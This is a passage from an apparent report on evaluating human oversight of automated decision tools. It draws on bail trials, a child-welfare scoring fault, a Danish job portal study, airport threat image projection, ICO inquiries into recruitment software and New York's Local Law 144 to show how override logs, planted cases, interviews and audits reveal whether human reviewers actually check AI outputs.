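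The *Human review* page of the audit toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log overrides with the reviewer's reasons, and to document how large a sample they check and what error rate they will tolerate. The reasons matter because an override isn't always an objection to the output. A recruiter may pass over the top-ranked applicant because the job starts on Monday and the applicant can't start then. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, points out that sentences also serve retribution and deterrence, so a judge can agree with a risk score and still depart from the recommendation.

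Evaluators can also use logs to check whom overrides help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice in Virginia varied with the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race, and that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences as a result. An employer could similarly compare override rates for applicants with foreign and domestic degrees. A difference would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove bias, since the software may make more mistakes about one group.

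Time per decision can rule out a careful review but can't confirm one. A recruiter who approves a rejection after three seconds hasn't read the CV, but one who takes three minutes may have been doing something else. Records of what the recruiter opened are more informative. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed such records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters opened a median of 16 full CVs per job but contacted a median of 21 people, so for some jobs they must have contacted people after reading only the summary in the search results.

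Recruiters' override rates are hard to compare. If one recruiter overrides 1 percent of recommendations and another 12 percent, the difference may come from the applications they receive, unless the employer assigns these at random. Even then, the rates don't show which recruiter is right. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test and differed widely in ability. The study's lead author, David Dobolyi, argues that organisations need to measure how good a reviewer is, as they would with an AI model. At Jobindex, by contrast, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation in the gender balance of the people they contacted.

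### Outcomes that nobody sees

Waiting to see what happens can show whether some decisions were right. If a recruiter invites someone the software rejected, and that person gets the job and does well, the override was probably right. But if the recruiter rejects someone the software recommended, nobody learns how that person would have done in the job.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court can see whether the defendants it releases commit another crime, but not whether the ones it detains would have. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including hiring, credit and medical testing.

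Suppose a recruiter overrides the software 20 times, inviting ten people it rejected and rejecting ten it recommended. Eight of the ten invited people do well. If all ten rejections were mistakes, the recruiter was right 8 times out of 20, and if none were, the recruiter was right 18 times. The share of good overrides is therefore between 40 and 90 percent, and the records alone can't narrow that range.

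Researchers can narrow the uncertainty about rejected applicants by assuming that they would have done as well as similar applicants whom the employer hired. But applicants who look similar in the database may have seemed very different in the interview. Similarly, judges can notice remorse or a gang tattoo, which the data don't include. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports a range of possible results in such cases, and gives a single estimate only under stronger assumptions about the missing outcomes.

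A second approach compares decision-makers who differ in strictness. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them commit a new crime. A strict judge releases 70 of 100, and ten of them do. Since the two groups of defendants should be alike on average, the 20 extra releases led to about eight extra crimes. This suggests that 40 percent of the people whom only the strict judge detains would have offended if released, provided the judges differ only in strictness. The comparison can't be used to estimate the rate among the ten people whom even the lenient judge detains.

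Kleinberg and colleagues used this method on bail decisions, trying several assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges had detained. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that strict judges detained extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest defendants. In simulations, following an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or detention by up to 41.9 percent. These figures assume that the algorithm replaces the judge, so they don't show what would happen if judges saw its advice and could reject it.

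A third approach treats agreement between experts as the right answer. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method that assumes a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers would consistently reject a case. This assumption is risky when oversight is meant to prevent discrimination. If all of an employer's recruiters mark down foreign degrees, the method would judge the software by their shared prejudice. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which works with child-welfare decisions, tests its version for this problem by simulating experts who share a bias.

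### Showing a judge the score in half of the cases

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by deciding at random which cases come with AI advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first trial of this kind with a risk score in a criminal court. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

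Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant can go free on a signed promise to return to court or must first deposit cash bail. The risk score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime, and comes with a recommendation. Court staff calculated it for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Case numbers followed the order of arrival, and prosecutors couldn't influence them.

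The first analysis covered 1,891 cases and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then used a slightly updated version of the data to show how randomisation gets round the missing outcomes. The counts for new crimes from the first analysis make the logic clear:

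| Out of every 100 cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed promise, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Signed promise, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Cash bail | 25.2 | 25.6 |

The judge can make two kinds of mistake: letting someone go on a promise who then commits a crime, and demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The second kind is invisible. But suppose that *g* out of every 100 defendants would commit no crime after a signed promise. Without the score, the judge gave 52.4 of them a promise, and so wrongly demanded cash from the rest:

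$$\text{mistakes without the score} = (g - 52.4) + 22.4 = g - 30.0$$

$$\text{mistakes with the score} = (g - 53.1) + 21.3 = g - 31.8$$

Nobody knows *g*, but the court allocated the score at random, so *g* should be about the same in both groups and cancels out when we subtract one line from the other. By this calculation, the score prevented slightly under two mistakes per 100 cases, a difference that chance could easily produce. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and is valid only if defendants don't behave differently because the judge saw a score.

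The trial also shows why an override rate needs a baseline. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5 percent of cases when the judge saw it and in 30.1 percent when the judge did not. The recommendation therefore changed the decision in only about 6 percent of cases, although an ordinary log would have shown agreement in about three quarters, which might look like heavy reliance. An employer can find its own baseline by hiding the ranking from recruiters for a random share of vacancies.

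Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had simply followed the recommendations. The court would have made significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge did with or without the score, largely because it would have required cash from too many people who posed no problem. The judge's overrides were therefore useful on balance, even though the advice didn't improve the judge's decisions.

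The final results came in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The score moved decisions modestly in its direction. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crimes, 45 percent were released on a promise to return to court when the court had the score, compared with 58 percent when it didn't. But the share of defendants who committed a new crime was almost the same, at 28 percent when the court had the score and 27 percent when it didn't, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

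The researchers suspect that the score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants, and that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. A deployer that looks only at outcomes could therefore miss a real change in how its staff decide, or blame overseers for not improving outcomes that no overseer could have improved.

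### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania made it possible to test whether hotline staff could recognise a wrong score, which the Dane County trial didn't test with its judge. In August 2016, Allegheny County gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that uses county records to estimate how likely it is that a child will be placed outside the home or that someone will report the family again. It displays a score from 1 to 20, and the staff decide whether to investigate. If the score for placement risk reaches 18, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

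For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some scores were wrong. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the ones they should have seen. The data included 11,802 reports to the hotline.

The workers did use the tool. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent to 71 percent after its introduction. But they didn't rely on its score alone. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases in which it was too low and about 30 percent of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases.

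They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases labeled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all cases with that label and about 45 percent of cases overall. Needing a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation may have discouraged them from doing so.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which were often correct when the tool's inputs were not. The law students who reviewed default judgments could similarly check the AI's answers against the documents. The hotline workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so the study can't show whether people who started later would do as well. As far as the study reports, the workers corrected individual scores without discovering the fault, and the physicians in the heart-sound trial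 missed something similar.

This is some of the best evidence that overseers can catch an AI's mistakes in real work, but it has limits. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off, and the errors were not assigned at random. The "correct" score is only what the tool would have calculated with the right inputs, and that may be a poor guide to a child's safety. The outcome data also have the usual gap, because no social worker visited the families whose cases the staff declined.

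Later research on bail suggests that people differ in their ability to improve on a tool. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could override a risk score and found that only some did better than its recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct particularly well.

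Nobody could reproduce the county's fault afterwards, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could do their analysis only because they had the scores that the tool had displayed. A deployer that stores only each applicant's current score, and overwrites it after every software update, can't find out later which scores its recruiters saw.

### Gender balance on a Danish job portal

The Jobindex study is closer to the recruiter's case. When an employer advertises a job on the Jobindex portal, the portal's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact. Since 2023, an AI has first given them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it for 21,695.

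The researchers divided the share of available women whom the recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be contacted, and 0.8 means that women were four fifths as likely as men.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, without human review | 0.699 |
| People contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |
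| People contacted when recruiters checked the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, people from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, people from the recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of human and AI was fairest. This conclusion is less certain than it appears, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, so it is naturally low for electricians and high for medical secretaries. If recruiters skipped the list more often when looking for electricians, they would have a lower ratio on those jobs without treating anyone differently. The gap is also small, at 0.041 according to the averages. The study's text gives it as 0.063, but that is the difference for the later searches alone.

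Comparing the AI and the recruiters on the same jobs gives stronger evidence, because the mix of jobs can't explain a difference between them. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the AI's top recommendations and 0.791 among the people recruiters picked from the list. The recruiters reduced the imbalance, though probably not deliberately, because Jobindex had hidden candidates' names, photos and gender. This result is more encouraging than the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which a discriminatory AI influenced professionals who barely followed its advice.

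A better gender ratio doesn't mean that the recruiters chose the right people. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, only how candidates responded, and 71 percent of candidates didn't respond. The ratio can also hide problems within occupations. In childcare, women supplied 64 percent of the CVs but were only 0.73 times as likely as men to hear from a recruiter. Jobindex could test whether the list itself made recruiters fairer by showing it for a random half of jobs, as the Dane County court did with its risk score.

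### Planted cases in live work

Airports have long tested their security staff with planted cases. In threat image projection, software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar operators and industrial inspectors. The planted images measure performance, counteract the tendency to miss rare targets, and give screeners feedback that, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, they would otherwise hardly ever get.

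The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) regulates the practice in detail. Under the consolidated version (European Commission, 2023), the system must give no sign that a planted image is coming, and must give the screener the result after each response or miss. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system stores individual results for at least 12 months. National authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date.

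The largest study of how well this works comes from a European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years. They asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance and not luck. If a test has a reliability of r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

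$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 images per screener, 0.8 required 159 and 0.9 required 357. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. By the last six months, the screeners were so good that it was harder to tell them apart, and even a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images per screener.

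A recruiter who reviews 400 applications a week, with cases planted at the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, would see about 12 planted cases a week and need eight weeks to reach even the lower figure of 93. The number of cases needed for recruiters could be quite different, since it depends on how much recruiters vary and how hard the cases are.

Buser and colleagues also compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who did better on the planted images were more likely to find the real items, so the images test a relevant skill. But screeners found 79 percent of the real items and a higher share of the planted images, some of which looked artificial and were easier to spot. Recruiters' hit rates on planted applications could likewise overstate their performance on real ones but still show who needs help.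 The airport's system also couldn't measure false alarms properly, because screeners reject many bags for harmless reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

For AI oversight, the closest equivalent is in the ICO toolkit, which lists as an option to consider "mystery shopping" exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". This could mean planting misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI, or challenging reviewers who disagree to see whether they give in. Both tests would be useful, since a recruiter who spots a wrong ranking but backs down when challenged hasn't corrected it. The page doesn't specify how many cases to plant, what score to expect or how to protect the people whose data the reviewer is handling.

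### Keeping planted cases from doing harm

De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised field trial of the effects they studied would not have been ethically feasible. If a hotline deliberately displayed low scores for children at high risk, some workers would believe the scores. Airport tests avoid this problem because the threat is fake and the real bag gets a proper check. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who caught a planted image had to examine the bag again without it.

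An employer can follow the same principle by planting fictitious applicants instead of giving real ones wrong scores. If a fictitious applicant appears in 12th place and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the recruiter won't see the real applicant who would have been 20th, so the software should show 21. The system must also block any invitation to the fictitious applicant and remove that applicant from the shortlist, the company's statistics and any data used to train the AI.

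Sometimes the test needs a real application, for instance because recruiters would recognise an invented one. The employer could then use a copy of an application for a vacancy it has already filled, with the applicant's identity removed. If it puts a wrong score on a live application, a different recruiter should make the actual decision using the correct score, because the first may find it hard to forget the wrong one. The employer also needs a way to call off the test, since forgetting to correct even one score could lose someone a job.

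Even a harmless planted case takes up time. On a child-welfare hotline, a fictitious call could keep a real caller waiting, so running such tests in training sessions would be safer. Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can also mislead screeners, who may assume a bag is safe once they see a message that it contains no planted image. Covert tests with real objects help counter this, and a recruiting team could use ordinary spot checks for the same purpose.

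The overseers deserve protection too. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, but not when. Recruiters should know the same, as well as what the employer will do with the results. Five planted cases are too few to justify disciplining someone, because a poor result would mostly reflect bad luck.

### What field data can't establish

Field data show how the product and the workplace perform together. If recruiters miss most errors, the records alone don't show whether the cause is the provider's screen or the employer's deadlines. Finding out requires a trial that changes only one of them at a time.

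Recorded outcomes can also be misleading. Whether someone is arrested again depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use missed court dates, which courts record themselves. In hiring, managers' performance ratings may reflect the same prejudice that the oversight is meant to correct. If managers underrate employees with foreign degrees, a recruiter who overrides an unfairly low ranking of such applicants will seem to be making mistakes.

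Each field study here describes particular people in one setting: a county court, a hotline, a job portal or an airport. A provider can use the results to decide what to test, but it can't assume that its customers' recruiters will perform like Allegheny's hotline staff. It also has no field data of its own until somebody uses the product, so its first evidence has to come from experiments or a supervised pilot.

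### How oversight changes over time

A good result in the first month may not last. As people get used to a system that is usually right, they may check it less, and if they rarely do the task unaided, they may lose the skill to notice errors. Both effects are plausible, but these field studies provide little evidence for either, partly because none of them measured overseers' unaided performance month after month.

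The limited evidence mostly points the other way. In Virginia, the sentencing tool's influence on judges shrank over time, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this should ease fears of automation bias. The decline offers some reassurance that judges don't follow the tool blindly, but judges who ignore a tool more often aren't necessarily overseeing it better. At the airport, the hit rate rose over four years, either because screeners improved or because they had come to recognise the planted images. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year, so screeners had plenty of time to become familiar with the rest.

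At Jobindex, the gender ratio among people contacted after recruiters had checked the list also improved over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that this happened because recruiters had learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio among the AI's own top recommendations also improved, even though nobody retrained the model. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from a change in the mix of people in the database.

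To separate these explanations, an employer needs to track both how many planted errors recruiters catch and how well they judge applications when they can't see the ranking.

| Planted errors caught | Accuracy without the AI | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Unchanged | Recruiters rely on the AI more |
| Fewer | Lower | Recruiters are losing the skill, and may also rely on the AI more |
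| More | Unchanged | Recruiters oversee the AI better, or recognise the planted errors |

An employer could hide the ranking for a random 5 percent of applications, or 20 a week for a team that handles 400, and have a panel judge the same applications independently. By the rule of thumb for trial size, detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent takes about 300 applications in each period, or 15 weeks' worth. The employer should also separately analyse the results of recruiters who joined after the software arrived. They may never have learned to judge applications without it, and a team average might not reveal this while most of the experienced recruiters remain.

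## Studying the organisations that build and use the systems

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Like any override rate, this figure doesn't show why officers followed the recommendations. They may have checked each case and agreed, had no time to check, or had a superior who disliked overrides.

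To find out whether human oversight works in practice, a researcher has to study the organisation. Interviews show how overseers understand their job and whom they think they may contradict. Observation shows how much time they have and how they use it. Documents show what the organisation told them to do and what it rewards. A pilot shows how staff react to a tool before it is in general use. A regulator can use all of these methods and has more power than most researchers to get answers.

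### Applications that nobody reads

In the UK, the ICO questioned employers about their hiring software between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, reports that many were probably making solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement. UK law allows most such decisions but requires safeguards for the applicants. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which is a higher bar than meaningful involvement, so decisions made without meaningful involvement also lack effective oversight.

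According to the *Introduction* to the ICO's report, staff searched the web and read case studies on the websites of more than ten software vendors to find employers that used automated tools. They looked for signs of automated decisions in the employers' privacy notices and careers pages, and chose 37 employers from a range of sectors, vendors and hiring stages. They met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. Some employers demonstrated their software from both the recruiter's and the applicant's side. The ICO also received privacy notices, records of how employers used personal data, and assessments of the risks to applicants.

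Most of the employers believed their software only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 (not necessarily the 16 it met by video) were probably letting the software decide. The employers had pointed out that hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage. This was true for successful applicants, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring ones.

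A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter describes a tool that labels applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green applicants, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager submits them.

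A researcher could easily miss this in an employer's time records. Suppose a manager spends five minutes on each of 40 green applicants, one minute on each of 60 amber ones and three seconds on each of 300 red ones. The average is 41 seconds per application, which looks like a brief review of everyone. If an interview reveals that the manager treats the colours differently, the researcher knows to analyse the times for each colour separately.

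Managers have an incentive to skip the red applications because it saves time. The ICO's *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. Reading them all at two minutes each would take one person about nine weeks. The company will reject 99 percent of the applicants, so most of the time it can save is time spent on them. The ICO found that the tension between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable at this point.

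Studying only the vendors would have given a different picture of how employers use recruitment software. In 2024 the ICO audited companies that make this software and gave them almost 300 recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). The ICO noted then that many vendors did not design or market their scores for making decisions but that employers could use them that way, and the later inquiry suggests that employers do.

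The figure of 16 out of 37 can't show how common the practice is, because the ICO chose employers that seemed likely to use automated tools. The ICO also relied on what employers told it and the material they provided, and didn't examine what happened to applicants. But employers had little reason to understate how many low-scoring applications their managers read, so the evidence that managers read few of them is more credible than the employers' assurances that people were in charge.

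Because they wrongly thought they weren't making automated decisions, they hadn't put the required safeguards in place, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. All 16 have agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations. According to the ICO's *Next steps* chapter, each has a deadline for improving, and the ICO has asked them for further information to show that they have done so.

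### Questions for an overseer

The EDPS briefing discusses twelve common assumptions about human oversight that are often wrong. Experiments are the best way to test three of them: that automation doesn't influence people's judgement, that people and machines work better together, and that explanations improve oversight. A researcher can use the other nine as a guide for interviews. Questions about specific events help, because people tend to answer general questions by describing what they are supposed to do.

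| Assumption | Question for the recruiter | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| The system works only in the conditions it was designed for | When did you last get an application that the software couldn't handle? | The provider's description of the intended use |
| The system hands unusual cases to a person | Which cases has it referred to you this month? | The system's record of referrals |
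| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | What did you do with the lowest-ranked applicants yesterday? | Observation of the recruiter at work |
| The overseer has the authority to decide | What happened the last time you overrode a score? | The manager's account of the same case |
| The overseer has the means to override | Can you show me how you would change this score? | The recruiter's attempt to do it |
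| Oversight can make up for the system's faults | Which faults are you expected to catch? | The provider's list of known faults |
| The overseer knows what to do | When should you override a score? | Other recruiters' answers and the written procedure |
| The overseer is able to do it | How many applications did you review yesterday, and what else were you doing? | Staffing and workload records |
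| The overseer has fitting intentions | What does your manager praise you for? | Targets, bonus rules and appraisal forms |

The EDPS describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An interviewer would have had to talk to the managers as well as the advisers to learn why the advisers held back.

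Robodebt, an Australian system, sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Training staff to spot errors would probably have achieved little while the targets stayed the same. Researchers may therefore learn more from the document that sets the targets than from the one that describes the review.

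High-level oversight bodies can also lack authority. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades when students could not sit their exams, and about 40 percent of them received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The EDPS chose these cases because oversight failed in them, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Interviews have the same limitation. Suppose managers discourage one in five of an employer's recruiters from overriding the system. Ten interviews with randomly chosen recruiters would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. But if two of the ten mention the problem, the true share of recruiters affected could be between about 3 and 56 percent. To measure how common the problem is, a researcher needs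 a larger survey or the employer's records.

### Two overseers and one problem

An interview with one overseer can miss problems that arise between overseers. Gaube and colleagues developed a documentation template that can expose these problems. The person filling it in describes the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them, then the overseers, their tools and the rules they work under. For each group of overseers, the person also records what the group monitors, how it assesses a risk, how it decides and what action it can take.

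In one example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches statistics across groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are fairness issues. Documenting these roles and the thresholds for decisions revealed a risk that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other (diffusion of responsibility).

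The completed template shows how this could happen. It lets all the overseers decide when to intervene, and lets both the technician and the compliance officers stop the scoring. Suppose the technician notices that applicants who speak English as a second language score 12 points lower than others. The technician reports the gap and waits for the compliance officers to judge whether it is unfair. They see that the scoring is still running and assume the technician doesn't consider the problem urgent. The system continues to mark these applicants down even though everyone has followed the template. The employer could prevent this by making the technician responsible for stopping the scoring whenever the gap exceeds 10 points, and giving a named compliance officer two days to decide what happens next.

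The template also shows a conflict in the hiring manager's job, which is to fill vacancies quickly but also to check whether the AI is suitable for each applicant. According to the entry on risks, problems may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time. The entries for the overseers' authority and intentions are missing. The instructions allow users to leave items out, so the gaps may mean nothing, but an interviewer should ask about them.

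Members of the research team completed the template for an illustrative case, not a real employer. The exercise shows that writing down roles can reveal a flaw in a plan, but not that employers who do so oversee their systems better. A compliance department that fills in the template alone may also describe how oversight ought to work rather than how it does. Having the hiring manager, the technician and a compliance officer complete it separately would reveal more. If they disagree about who may stop the software, the employer can discover the problem before it affects an applicant.

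### Staff who distrust the tool

In fields that have barely adopted AI, such as the courts, a researcher may have no overseers to interview and need a pilot to study how people would use it. Verfassungsblog describes a pilot in which paralegals at the court in 's-Hertogenbosch told the researcher, Manuela van der Put, that they distrusted her AI tool. People tend to be polite about a system when talking to the researcher behind it, so the paralegals' distrust is more credible than praise would have been.

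A warning about automation bias, as in Article 14(4)(b), could give these paralegals another reason to avoid the tool. That isn't necessarily bad for the people whose cases they handle, because Article 14 aims to reduce risk, and an unused tool can't mislead anyone. It would become a problem if the court made the tool compulsory and the paralegals started clicking through outputs they neither trusted nor read. The tool's records would then show high agreement, and an auditor might mistake the paralegals' distrust for over-reliance.

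The pilot shows why it is worth finding out which mistake users tend to make before deciding what to warn them about. Interviewers should also ask why users distrust a tool. The paralegals' distrust was a sign of good monitoring if they had caught the tool making mistakes. If they instead feared for their jobs or found the tool slow, their distrust is little evidence of how well they could oversee it, and the remedy would be different.

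### Looking for compliance from outside

When a law requires organisations to publish information, researchers can check compliance without the organisations' cooperation. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and gender bias every year. Employers must post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't require human oversight, but research on it shows how much an outsider can learn from public documents.

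For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in its summary, *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, that job seekers can't be expected to find or use this information.

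The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. *Auditing Work* (2024) explains that the law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially" assists it, meaning that its output must be the main reason for a decision. Two employers with identical software can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Employers make this judgement themselves, with what *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion".

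An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Eighteen audits would mean 90 percent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 9 percent if 200 did. Counting more audits doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because nobody knows how many audits the law required. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem after finding 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits by November 2024.

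An employer can avoid the audit by claiming that its recruiters make up their own minds, much as British employers told the ICO. To check this claim, someone would have to study how recruiters use the scores.

Interviews helped to explain the small number of audits. For *Auditing Work*, researchers interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, and two of them separately coded each interview. The researchers found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

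Even a published audit may leave out the recruiters. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process. The law also sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, publishing the results in December 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's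 auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article. People who assess compliance from documents may therefore reach very different results, so a second person should independently review a sample of the same cases, and the researcher should report how often the two agree.

The agency had received only two complaints in two years. This is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants are often unaware that AI tools are screening them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The agency also had trouble identifying breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the same announcement. The city has promised improvements and has passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which requires a study of how such tools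 affect employees.

### Getting past the official account

Organisations often control what outsiders can see. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement when it offered to help review Ofqual's grading algorithm. A regulator has more leverage. The ICO ran a voluntary inquiry but reserved the right to act on serious breaches, and it obtained information from all 37 employers. Researchers without such powers can ask former employees or trade unions, although people who left on bad terms may give a one-sided account.

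A survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) found that 84 percent of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, and 2 percent report no oversight. The survey covers many uses besides hiring, so it doesn't contradict the ICO's inquiry. But a manager who glances at applicants marked red before rejecting them could honestly claim to check the outputs. A better question would ask how many of the last 20 rejected applications the manager had opened.

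Lists of AI systems have a similar weakness. According to City & State (2026), a state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that doesn't show how many tools agencies left out. Researchers could compare the list with purchasing records and software licences, which agencies keep for other reasons.

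Those who refuse to take part in a study may have more to hide than those who agree, or may just be busier. *Auditing Work* got its 16 interviews from 42 invitations, and some auditors who had published audits under the law declined. Researchers can at least compare the two groups on public information, such as size, sector and the vendor they use. The direction of the bias isn't always obvious. Employers that talk to a regulator voluntarily may be unusually confident about their compliance, which makes it more worrying that the ICO disagreed with so many of them.

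An organisation that knows a visit is coming can remind staff of the procedure, clear the backlog and put forward its best recruiter for the interview. This needn't be dishonest, but the researcher then sees better practice than usual. To limit this effect, the researcher can choose the interviewee from the staff rota, ask for documents that predate the first contact, and compare logs from before the announcement with those from the week of the visit. If the typical time spent on a low-scoring application rises from three seconds to forty, the earlier figure better reflects how the employer normally treats these applicants. Repeating the comparison six months later would show whether the improvement lasted.

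## Technical tests of the AI system and its oversight functions

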